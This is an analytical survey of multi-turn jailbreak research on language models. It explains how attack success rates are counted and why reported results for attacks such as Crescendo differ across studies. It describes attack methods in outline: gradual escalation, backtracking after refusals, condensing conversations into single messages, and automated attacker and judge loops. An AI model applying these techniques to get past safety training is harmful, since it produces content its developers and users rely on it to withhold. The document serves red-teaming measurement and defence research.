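# Multi-turn attacks on frontier language models and the reproducibility of red-teaming results

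## What a multi-turn attack is and how its success is counted

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to lead a language model, over several messages, into giving an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. Companies that build chat models train them to decline certain requests, such as help with malware or fraud, and often add filters. An input or conversation that gets the forbidden answer anyway is called a jailbreak, and deliberately looking for such failures is called red teaming. A single-turn attack uses only one message. In a multi-turn attack, the tester either plans the messages in advance or writes each one after seeing how the model replied.

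Red teaming used to be mainly a way to find faults, and one bad answer was enough for that. Increasingly, though, testers publish an attack success rate (ASR), which readers use to rank models by safety or attacks by strength. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that such rankings often lack support, partly because studies give the same name to different quantities.

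### The conversation and the test loop

A chat model stores nothing between messages. Each time the user writes, the chat program sends the model the conversation so far with the new message at the end, and the model produces a reply to the whole of it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this down as follows. Let q_t be the attacker's message at turn t, r_t the reply, and H_t the history, that is, all the pairs of message and reply up to and including turn t. If M is the target model (the model under attack), then

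r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1))

At turn 1 the history is empty, so the formula describes a single-turn attack. From turn 2 on, the model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers.

A safety check that reads only q_t therefore has less context than the model. A late message may be little more than a pronoun and a request for more detail, and the pronoun may be clear only from earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason such attacks work. They say many safeguards are most reliable when the harmful aim is explicit and contained in a single turn, whereas in these attacks each message can look harmless while the conversation as a whole moves towards the aim. They add that by the time the request becomes specific, the model may already have accepted part of the framing. They start from this explanation and do not test it in their experiments. A filter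 that reads all of H_t has the missing context, but it still has to recognise an aim that no single message states.

Few researchers type these conversations by hand any more. In an automated test a second language model, the attacker model, writes the messages, and a judge (a person, a classifier or a third language model) decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker. The test starts from one behaviour x, which is a harmful request from a fixed list, and then repeats four steps:

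1. The attacker model takes x, the history and any earlier verdicts, and writes q_t.
2. The target model receives H_(t−1) and q_t and returns r_t.
3. The judge compares r_t, or the whole of H_t, with x and returns a verdict: yes or no in some tests, a score on a scale in others.
4. A control rule reads the verdict and chooses whether to continue to the next turn, retry the present one, restart from an earlier point or stop.

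Attacks differ in how they carry out these steps. Some send a sequence of messages planned before the conversation begins. Others, such as Crescendo, which moves toward its goal gradually, write each message based on the target's last reply. Some also use backtracking, in which the program responds to a refusal by removing the refused message from the conversation and trying another in its place. The target then continues from a history that contains no refusal, though the refusal remains in the tester's log. The number of turns in the final conversation can therefore be much smaller than the number of queries the attack used.

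All of this uses queries, and a study has to cap them. The budget is the set of caps on turns, retries, restarts, parallel conversations and total queries. Without the budget, readers can't tell from a published success rate how hard the attacker tried.

The judge's verdict steers the attack in step 4 and may also decide the final score. If one judge does both, the program stops as soon as that judge rates the attack a success, and the judge's mistakes directly affect the result.

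### Attack success rate and its variants

Most studies define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of behaviours for which the judge records a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) formalise this for n behaviours with up to K replies each. They score a behaviour 1 if any of its replies passes the judge and 0 otherwise, then average the scores to get the ASR. They point out that the result is "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because most readers will take it to mean the share of attacks that succeed.

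Some studies do count something closer to that. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), one of the standard test sets, defines ASR as the percentage of test cases that bring out the behaviour, where a test case is one input the attack writes. The two definitions agree if the attack writes a single input per behaviour. If it writes ten and one works, the behaviour counts as 10% under *HarmBench*'s definition and 100% under the other.

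ASR@k makes the number of tries explicit. It is the share of behaviours for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A tester could simply make k attempts and look, but the answer would depend on luck. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses a steadier estimate, borrowed from the testing of code-writing models. The tester makes n attempts per behaviour, with n well above k, counts the c successes and computes

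ASR@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would all be failures. Averaging the result over the behaviours gives the rate for the set.

Researchers running a multi-turn test must define what counts as an attempt. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the standard practice is to judge only the last reply and treat the whole conversation as one attempt, which keeps the comparison with single-turn attacks fair. Researchers can also treat every turn as an attempt and count a success wherever it occurs. If a model gives the harmful answer at turn 3 but refuses at turn 5, the last turn, only the second method counts a success.

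An invented example shows how much these choices can change the result. A tester runs three conversations on each of ten behaviours, A to J, and ends each conversation at the first success or after five messages.

- On A and B all three conversations succeed, each at the third message.
- On C, D and E one conversation out of three succeeds, at the fourth message.
- On F to J nothing succeeds.

The total is 30 conversations and 135 messages (18 for A and B, 42 for C to E, and 75 for the rest), with nine successes.

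| Unit counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9 of 135 | 6.7% |
| Conversations | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Behaviours, one attempt (ASR@1) | (2 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 | 30% |
| Behaviours, two attempts (ASR@2) | (2 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 | 40% |
| Behaviours, three attempts (ASR@3) | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Behaviours where all three attempts succeed | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The last row uses a rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which measures whether an attack works reliably by counting it as successful only if every attempt succeeds. For the same model, more attempts can only lower the success rate under this rule, while they can only raise it under ASR@k.

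All six rates are valid, but each estimates a different true quantity (the estimand) and suits a different concern. ASR@k with a large k suits someone worried about a patient attacker who needs only one success. The rate per conversation suits someone who wants to know how a typical attacked conversation ends. The rate per message is useful for working out how many replies a reviewer must read for each harmful one, but for little else, and it would also drop if the program kept sending messages after a success. A reader therefore can't take 50% from one study and 30% from another and infer that the first model is weaker.

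Anyone could recompute the table from full logs, but nobody can calculate the other figures from the headline figure alone. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of their published code. Metric names don't help much either, since two studies they cite both report a "Top-1" rate but mean different things by it.

### Two common test sets, and the error in a rate

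Many multi-turn studies take their behaviours from one of two collections, both from 2024. One of these, HarmBench, has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 involve an image. The text behaviours include 200 self-contained requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted material and 100 that come with a supporting passage. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for developing attacks and defences and kept 410 for the final test, so that nobody would tune a method on the behaviours used to test it.

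*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 behaviours, ten in each of ten categories of misuse. Of these, 55 are new and the rest come from earlier sets, including HarmBench. Each behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, used to detect models that refuse everything. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, blocked every attack from one well-known program, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

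The collections also set different rules for parts of the procedure. HarmBench lets the target write 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), because it found that reply length could shift the measured success rate by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of the time. JailbreakBench's default is 150 tokens. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if, for instance, the resulting code has errors, while JailbreakBench's judge looks for specific harmful details.

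Both procedures assume one message and one reply. Researchers who study multi-turn attacks borrow the list of behaviours but use their own attack loop, budget and often their own judge, as Zhang and colleagues do with 159 of HarmBench's requests. A reader who sees "tested on HarmBench" therefore learns little more than which requests the attacker started from.

A hundred behaviours is also a small sample. If the true rate is p and the test uses n behaviours, the standard error of the measured rate is

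sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is sqrt(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. About 95% of such samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 60%. At p = 0.9, the standard error is three points. It is at most about four points with the 159 behaviours in *MT-JailBench*, and about seven with the 50 that Nguyen and colleagues use. A tester needs four times as many behaviours to halve the error.

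Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose one model scores 50% and another 60%, each on its own hundred behaviours. The standard error of the difference is sqrt(0.0025 + 0.0024) = 0.07, so the ten-point gap is less than one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The error is usually smaller when both models face the same hundred behaviours, because requests that are hard to get past one model tend to be hard to get past the other. Calculating that smaller error requires the result for each behaviour, not just the two totals. The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. It gives an error of zero when there are no successes in a hundred, yet a model with a true rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

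The n in the formula has to be the number of independent cases. In the invented example, n is 10, the number of behaviours, because messages in one conversation depend on each other and three conversations on one behaviour tend to end alike. The 50% in the table therefore has a standard error of about 16 points. Using the 135 messages as n would wrongly give a success rate of 6.7% with a standard error of two points.

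Even a correct standard error describes only how much the rate would vary if another set of behaviours were drawn from the same source. It treats the behaviours as a random sample, although people picked them by hand for variety. A judge that errs in one direction, or a larger k, changes the rate without widening the standard error. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability, which larger samples improve, from validity, which they don't.

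### Repeating an attack on a newer model

Researchers have three ways to test whether an old attack still works on a new model, and all three are called "replication."

In a replay, researchers send the original study's stored messages to the new model. This takes little effort and can be repeated exactly. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, archives prompts, replies and verdicts partly to make replays possible. One attack in the archive, GCG, appends a computed string of characters to a request. Chao and colleagues report that the strings, found on an open model, had succeeded on 47% of behaviours with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and on 4% with GPT-4. After the release of the archive, the rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. The replay doesn't show whether a fresh search would have found new strings that worked as well as the old ones. Chao and colleagues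 note that attacks reused against added defences give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the same applies to attacks reused on new models.

The bound is looser for a multi-turn attack. The attacker, human or machine, wrote the third message of the stored conversation in answer to the old model's second reply. The new model gives a different second reply, so the third message may respond to something the new model never said. If a replay succeeds, the old weakness is still there, but a failure shows only that this particular sequence no longer works.

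A re-run starts the original attack program again, so that it adapts to the new model's replies. It is the better test of whether the attack method still succeeds. It needs the original code, the same budget and ideally the same attacker model and judge, though the last two may be hard to get. Mazeika and colleagues warned in 2024 that closed models used as judges can change without notice and may be gone within a year. The same is true of closed attacker models. If a re-run uses a newer attacker model and judge as well as a new target model, any of the three could account for a different success rate.

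When no usable code is available, researchers rewrite the program from the published description. If the new version succeeds, it can show that the idea works without the original team's software. A failure is harder to interpret, because the new version may contain mistakes. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns papers into runnable attacks, examined the six re-implementations that fell furthest short of their published success rates, by 16.2 percentage points on average. Further corrections to the programs improved five of the six and reduced the average gap to 7.6 points, so more than half of the shortfall came from errors in the re-implementations. Multi-turn attacks consist largely of rules for control flow and retries, and small differences in these were enough to lower the success rate.

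A fairly simple safeguard is to run the new program on the old target first. If it reproduces the old rate, a lower rate on the newer model is evidence about the newer model. If the old target is no longer available, it remains unclear whether the lower rate is due to the newer model or the new program.

### The model and the system around it

The system that answers a tester's messages may include more than a model. Mazeika and colleagues separate model-level defences, which change the model's behaviour (by training it to refuse, for example), from system-level defences, which leave the model unchanged and add something outside it, most commonly a filter on its inputs or outputs. Testers can download an open model and run it without system-level defences, but when they test a closed model over the internet, a refusal may come from the model or from a filter applied before or after it.

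The JailbreakBench results show how much the defences around a model can change an attack's success rate, even when the model's weights stay the same. One attack got past Llama-2 on 90% of behaviours when the model had no added defence. Chao and colleagues then sent the same stored messages to the model behind a filter that blocks statistically odd text, and the rate was 73%. Behind a different defence, which deletes parts of the message and checks what remains, it was 25%. Because these messages were replayed, an attacker who adapted to the defences might have done better.

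Zhang and colleagues treat their success rates on closed models as measurements of systems, and say that the safety classifiers around OpenAI's GPT-5 may be one influence on them. Testing the system suits a company that wants to know what users can get out of its product, but it can't establish that a new round of training has made the model more resistant, because the company can add or adjust a filter without changing the model. If the rate on a closed product is lower a year later, the cause may be better training, a new filter or both, and outsiders often can't tell which.

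## Crescendo and gradual escalation

Crescendo is an early automated multi-turn attack that later studies keep using as a baseline, so several groups have published success rates for it. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all then at Microsoft, introduced it in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The peer-reviewed version appeared at USENIX Security in 2025.

The attack opens with a harmless question on the general subject of the forbidden request. Each later message asks for slightly more, usually by pointing to something in the model's last reply instead of naming the goal. If the model refuses, the attacker backtracks and tries another message. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The researchers expect the attack's harmless-looking messages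 to be hard to filter.

The researchers first ran Crescendo by hand. They wrote 15 tasks in eight categories, including weapons, drugs, profanity and political misinformation, and tried ten of them on seven chat services and models, with at most four attempts per task. The attack worked in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of these, Google's Gemini service filtered the answer after the model had written it. The researchers still counted both as successes because the same model gave the answer when they reached it without the filter. That is reasonable for a test of the model, but the product had blocked the attack.

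### Crescendomation and the first evaluation

To measure success rates they built a program, Crescendomation, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 is both the attacker model and the judge. As attacker, GPT-4 receives a description of the method with examples of successful attacks, a log of its earlier questions with summaries of the replies, and the verdicts so far. As judge it has three separate jobs:

- The refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a filter stepped in. If so, the program backtracks, but the attacker model keeps a record of the refused message.
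- The main judge decides whether the reply accomplishes the task, and gives a yes or no, a score from 0 to 100 and a reason.
- The secondary judge reads that reason and can reverse the verdict.

The researchers added the secondary judge because GPT-4 sometimes judged that an answer completed the task but refused to call it a success, saying that would break its safety rules. They say the extra check makes some mistakes, but far fewer than it corrects. They also checked the highest-scoring answers by hand for false successes. Because the same judges also guide the attack, their remaining mistakes can affect the final score.

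Each run allowed ten turns and ten backtracks, and each task got ten independent runs. A run counted as a success if the judges approved any reply in it. The paper gives both the share of successful runs and the ASR@10.

The main test used 50 tasks from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. Against GPT-4, Crescendomation succeeded in 56.2% of runs and on 49 of the 50 tasks (98%). Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs and on all 50 tasks. Four earlier attacks, run for comparison, succeeded in 22 to 40% of runs on GPT-4 and 24 to 42% on Gemini Pro. On 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, with GPT-4 as the target, Crescendomation succeeded in 63.2% of runs and on 91% of requests. The one earlier attack in that test succeeded in 38.9% of runs and on 70% of requests.

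The abstract gives Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 as "29-61% higher performance", which is easy to misread. Those percentages are the gap divided by Crescendo's own rate: (56.2 − 40.0)/56.2 is 29%, and (56.2 − 22.0)/56.2 is 61%. The lead is 16 to 34 percentage points.

Some baselines were also less faithful to the original methods than others. Russinovich and colleagues used published code where it existed and used GPT-4 wherever a method needed an attacker model. They found no code for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, so they wrote their own version. It drew its examples from a different dataset and used 100 instead of the recommended 128, partly to fit GPT-4's input limit. This version was the only baseline in the HarmBench test, so part of Crescendo's lead there may come from these changes weakening the baseline.

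Some of Crescendomation's successes are weak evidence that gradual escalation works. It succeeded against GPT-4 at least once on each of the 15 original tasks, but on two of them its fastest success came with the first message. GPT-4 evidently didn't always refuse those two requests, so success on them doesn't require escalation. On the other 13 tasks, the fastest success took between two and seven turns.

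The results depended on the budget. With no backtracks, one of the 15 tasks still succeeded in every run on GPT-4, while another became difficult. Doubling the number of turns made up for part of the loss. In a separate test, the researchers wrapped every message to GPT-4 in a reminder to stay within its safety rules. Two published versions of this defence lowered the success rate on the harder tasks. Raising the limits from ten to twenty partly restored it, including on a task where the attack had failed under the standard budget.

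They also took conversations that had succeeded on other models and replayed them against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The replays still succeeded at least 90% of the time on one task, but their success rate fell to nearly zero on two others. Like other replay results, these rates are lower bounds. The automated rates are also lower bounds, at least for a skilled human attacker, since the researchers succeeded by hand on all nine HarmBench requests where the program had failed.

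### Why earlier context might change the answer

Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the model gradually produces enough related text to override its safety training. They tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2 70b, an open model whose word probabilities they could read directly. Their example was a three-message conversation that led to a paragraph containing a swear word. Their proxy for success was the probability that the model would begin its reply with a word signalling agreement.

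The model had a 36.2% chance of agreeing to the second message when it was sent alone and a 99.99% chance when it followed the first exchange. For the third message, the chance was 99.9% after both earlier exchanges and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the third message named the word instead of referring back to the conversation.

The Crescendo researchers then added the model's previous reply to the prompt one sentence at a time, testing the final request after each addition. The probability of agreement generally rose as the reply grew, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. One sentence had an especially large effect, but the probability still reached 100% after they removed it, so the accumulated text seems to matter more than any single sentence. These results come from one mild request to one model, and a reply that begins agreeably can still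 leave out what the attacker wanted.

### A defence built for single messages

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model to explain why multi-turn jailbreaks work. The Microsoft team, which includes two of Crescendo's inventors, attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and a version of it hardened with "circuit breakers".

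Circuit breakers are a form of extra training that works on a model's representations. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in this model) that depends on the token and its context. Zou and colleagues, who developed the defence in 2024, train the model to change these numbers for harmful answers. For a request p and a harmful answer r, the training minimises

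max(0, cos(R_old(p, r), R_new(p, r)))

where R_old and R_new are the representations of the answer in the original and the retrained model, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The expression reaches zero once the two are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps the representations of harmless text close to what they were. If the retrained model starts on a harmful answer, its output should then break down before it becomes useful. In one of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues print, the hardened model answers a direct request with gibberish.

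They used PyRIT, Microsoft's open toolkit for red teaming, to run Crescendo on ten harmful requests, 20 times per request on each model. Each run allowed up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and a language model judged the replies against written criteria for each request. The judge scored 64.2% of runs against the ordinary model and 54.2% of runs against the hardened one as successes. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that single-turn attacks unseen in training succeeded against circuit breakers 3.8% of the time on average.

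The 54.2% and 3.8% figures come from different teams that used different attacks, requests and judges, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. The comparison within the study is cleaner because both models faced the same requests under the same limits, and there the defence lowered the rate by only ten points. Its effect was also uneven. Two of the ten requests account for nearly two thirds of the average drop, and the hardened model's rate ranged from 7.1% for one request to 94.4% for another. Treating the ten requests as a random sample gives a standard error of about nine points for the hardened model's rate.

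The published rates also don't fit 20 counted runs per request, which could only give multiples of 5%. For the hardened model, all the figures fit 83 successes in 153 runs, which would mean that 47 of the planned 200 runs are missing from the calculation. If every missing run was a failure, the overall rate would be 41.5%, still far above 3.8%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the missing runs.

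The automated scoring is another source of doubt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that scores from the language models used as judges did not always match the team's own definition of a successful jailbreak. For the detailed analysis, they therefore carried out five attacks by hand and checked that each final answer met the written criteria. This gives more confidence that those five attacks succeeded, but the 54.2% figure still depends on the automated scoring.

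### What the internal measurements found

The team trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the representations of each of the two models. The training data were 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful examples, each a single request and its answer. On held-out text of the same kind, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

The team then took the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations and varied how much of the conversation came before it, without changing the answer. The probes usually classed a larger share of the answer's tokens as harmful when given only the last exchange. Adding the exchange before it generally caused a sharp drop, and with the full conversation, the probes classed most tokens as harmless. The firearms conversation didn't show the sharp drop. When the researchers replaced the conversation before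 the same answer with the direct harmful request, the share classed as harmful rose considerably.

Two further tests examined the role of the model's own replies. In one, the researchers put the earlier conversation into a single user message, removing the markers of who wrote what. The probe results barely changed, and the condensed version usually still got a harmful answer. In the other, they stopped the model from using its earlier replies when it processed the final answer. This raised the harmful share clearly in some conversations and only slightly in others, where the user's messages seemed to have more influence. The content of the context therefore seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it, which qualifies the original account's greater emphasis on the model's own output.

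Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that gradual escalation works because no single message contains enough harmful context to move the model out of the "benign" region of its representations. On this explanation, the model complies at each step and still represents the harmful answer as benign at the last one. Circuit breakers would fail for the same reason, because they train the model to react to representations typical of harmful single requests.

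The five conversations show that a probe that is almost perfect on single requests can classify a harmful answer that met the criteria as harmless. They can't show how often this happens, or that it causes the attack to succeed. All five attacks succeeded, so there are no failed conversations for comparison. If failed attempts of the same length showed the same drift, the drift would not explain success. The probes were also trained on single exchanges, so they may not measure harmfulness in a long conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some other difference between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations. A stronger test would change the representations during a conversation and check whether the model starts refusing again.

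### Crescendo's success rates in different papers

Other groups have mostly run Crescendo as a baseline for their own attacks. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025), a paper on an attack that searches many conversations in parallel, gives Crescendo five turns instead of ten. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original limits of ten turns and ten backtracks but uses its own instructions for the attacker model. In the table, "one attempt" is the success rate of a single run, or the average across runs if the study made several. The last column gives the share of requests with at least one success.

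| Study | Target | Requests | Attacker model | Judge | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50, AdvBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4, two stages | 56.2% | 98% (ten) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100, HarmBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4, two stages | 63.2% | 91% (ten) |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10, own | Language model in PyRIT | Language model with written criteria | 64.2% | – |
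| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 10, own | Language model in PyRIT | Language model with written criteria | 54.2% | – |
| Zhou and Arel | GPT-4 | 100, JailbreakBench | Mixtral | GPT-4-based | 31.7% | 70.9% (ten) |
| Zhou and Arel | Llama-3.1-70B | 100, JailbreakBench | Mixtral | GPT-4-based | 28.0% | 77.0% (ten) |
| Novikova and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15, original Crescendo tasks | Mistral Large | CompassJudge-32B | 20.0% | 26.7% (five) |
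| Novikova and colleagues | GPT-4o | 90, HarmBench | Mistral Large | CompassJudge-32B | 4.4% | 6.7% (five) |
| Novikova and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 15, original Crescendo tasks | Mistral Large | CompassJudge-32B | 13.3% | 26.7% (five) |

Differences in settings could plausibly explain much of the gap between 56.2% and 31.7% on GPT-4. Zhou and Arel used different requests and a different attacker model, and allowed half as many turns. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) found that the turn limit matters when they re-implemented Crescendo at Meta as a baseline for *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, also with a five-turn limit. Crescendo needed more turns than their own attack to reach its best rate.

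The ten-attempt figures suggest that the choice of requests matters too. If every JailbreakBench request had the same 31.7% chance of success in each run, at least one of ten independent runs would succeed on about 98% of the requests. Zhou and Arel report 70.9%, so some requests must be much harder than others. A test set with more hard requests will give a lower rate however many times the attacker tries.

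The source of the Tempest paper's GPT-4 baseline is less clear. A count over 100 requests can't produce 70.9%, although an average over repeated tests could. The Llama-3.1-70B figures are all whole numbers. The same table gives 87.9% on GPT-4 for GOAT, an attack by Pavlova and colleagues, who report 88% on GPT-4 Turbo. Zhou and Arel may have taken the GPT results from that earlier paper, but the match doesn't prove it. If they did, the target was GPT-4 Turbo, and those rows used a different attacker and judge from the ones listed.

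The results of Novikova and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the original. Crescendomation had succeeded at least once against GPT-4 on all 15 of the original tasks. Their version succeeded on four of them against GPT-4o, in five runs each. GPT-4o is a later model and may resist better, and five runs give fewer chances than ten. But a newer model can't explain the gap on Llama-3-8B, where Bullwinkel and colleagues report 64.2% success per run and Novikova and colleagues 13.3%, with the same nominal limits on turns and backtracks. Even with so few requests, that 51-point gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

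The two studies differ in other ways too. Novikova and colleagues cut the target's replies at 512 tokens, which could leave a long answer incomplete, and their judge checks whether a reply is correct, complete and useful. They note that their absolute rates are specific to that judge. Their attacker instructions lack the examples of successful attacks that Crescendomation received, so their program may be a weaker version of the method. The size of the attacker model doesn't seem to explain the gap, at least within the Mistral family, because the smaller of their two attackers did slightly better than the larger one against GPT-4o on the HarmBench requests. Neither study varies the judge, the instructions and the requests one at a time, so their results don't show how many of the 51 points each accounts for.

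The nominal limits may not show how many queries each version allowed. In the pseudocode that Russinovich and colleagues published, a refused message uses up one of the ten turns, so a run would end after ten queries. Novikova and colleagues don't count a turn that ends in a backtrack, and they allow up to twenty queries. If the original program followed its pseudocode, the later version allowed more queries and still scored lower.

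The high rates in the table all come from teams that include Crescendo's inventors, and the low ones from teams proposing a competing attack. This gap could arise without anyone skewing a result, because inventors know how to get their method working, while other teams have less reason to spend weeks tuning it as a baseline. The many-shot baseline in the original Crescendo paper had the same problem. A low baseline rate is therefore weak evidence that Crescendo has stopped working, and a high rate from the inventors may be hard for others to reach.

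Some published figures don't fit the table's columns. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) runs Crescendo as three conversations of eight rounds each and counts every round as an attempt. This gives an ASR@24, which a reader could easily mistake for 24 separate conversations. Zhang and colleagues have since compared Crescendo with other attacks using the same budget and judges, which removes many of these differences.

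## Whether several turns do more than several tries

A Crescendo run allows up to ten turns and ten backtracks, so the attacker has many chances to succeed. The success rates therefore can't show whether gradual escalation works better than giving a single-turn attacker as many chances.

A conversation can help an attacker in three ways. The earlier messages may change how the model answers the same request. Each further message is another attempt. The attacker can also read a refusal before writing the next message. Someone who opens a new chat for each attempt also gets extra attempts and feedback, so only the influence of the earlier messages is unique to multi-turn attacks.

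If earlier turns have little influence on a model's later replies, a developer who makes the model withstand many varied single messages also protects it against most multi-turn attacks. If they have a large influence, single-message tests miss a separate weakness.

Yang, Lee and colleagues took the sceptical side in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025). Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, cite it as raising the question of whether an attack needs the conversational history at all. Ordinary success rates can't show whether it does, because most comparisons between conversations and single messages change several things at once.

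### Human testers against single-turn programs

Much of the case for a separate weakness rests on human testers at Scale AI, a company that does commercial red teaming. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had them attack four defences through a chat interface. All four were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra safety training:

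- circuit breakers, the defence that Bullwinkel and colleagues later attacked with Crescendo
- LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to its internal representations
- DERTA, which trains it to refuse even partway through an answer
- CYGNET, a closed product that also uses circuit breaking

The testers worked through 240 HarmBench behaviours, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. A second tester started from scratch if the first succeeded only partly, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open defences. For CYGNET, they quote the automated results from its developers' paper and warn against comparing them directly with the human rate.

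| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The abstract gives a success rate of over 70% for human attackers, against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. The human rate exceeds 70% for three of the four defences. The contrast with automated attacks is weakest for DERTA, where the six automated attacks together succeeded on 68.3% of behaviours.

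Chance can't explain the gaps, since the standard error of each rate is about three points at most. Lenient judging of the human attacks probably doesn't explain them either. GPT-4o had to confirm every success that the human reviewers approved, and it rejected between 6 and 12% of them, depending on the defence. For the automated attacks, a person reviewed whatever GPT-4o had flagged, and a success counted only if both agreed.

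Li and colleagues compared people who had many turns with programs that had one, so human skill and budget varied along with the number of turns. They limited the testers' time but not their queries. In a survey afterwards, testers mentioned going back to an earlier point and taking the conversation in another direction, so a successful conversation may be the last of several versions. Li and colleagues themselves warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

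The automated results show how much extra attempts can help. On DERTA, the best single attack succeeded on 35.0% of behaviours, and trying all six nearly doubled that. On LAT, trying all six raised the rate only from 5.8% to 10.0%, still 65 percentage points below the human testers' rate. More attempts with the same programs probably would not have closed that gap. A skilled person limited to one message per chat might have closed much of it, but no tester worked under that limit.

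Li and colleagues report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't show that the testers needed the extra turns, because they were free to keep talking and had no reason to look for a shorter route.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automated Crescendo attacks got past circuit breakers in 54.2% of runs on ten requests. Human testers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 behaviours, with up to three testers trying each. The similar rates are a little evidence that human skill may not be essential for getting past this defence, but they are not directly comparable because one counts runs and the other counts behaviours.

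Li and colleagues published the successful attacks as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset (MHJ), which has 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, or about five per conversation. Some of the conversations come from a separate test on a model trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. The researchers removed the models' replies and many of the most sensitive requests. Other researchers can send the remaining messages to new models. MHJ contains only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often such attacks fail.

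### The same conversations as single messages

Li and colleagues suggested that future work could condense multi-turn attacks into a single turn. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with all 537 MHJ conversations. On each of four models, they sent the original messages in order and judged only the last reply. They also sent single-message versions, which a simple program had merged using three alternative layouts. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a method for rating harmful answers, and they counted a score of 0.25 or more as a success.

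| Target | Original conversation | One message, range over the three layouts | Success with any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The abstract reports attack success rates of 70.6 to 95.9% for the condensed messages, up to 17.5 points higher than for the original conversations. Both figures come from the last column, where the attacker gets three attempts with single messages but only one with a conversation, in effect comparing an ASR@3 with an ASR@1. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case, since a real attacker may not be able to try every layout.

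With one attempt each, the condensed messages and the original conversations succeeded about equally often. The condensed messages had a higher success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and layout, and a lower one in the other six. Averaged over models and layouts, the condensed messages succeeded 78.5% of the time and the conversations 76.8%. This favours the sceptics, because the same words worked about as well without the exchange of replies.

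The comparison puts the conversations at a disadvantage, however, because the multi-turn condition replays messages that the testers wrote for defended versions of Llama-3-8B. Testers who could adapt their messages to GPT-4o might have exceeded 71.5%.

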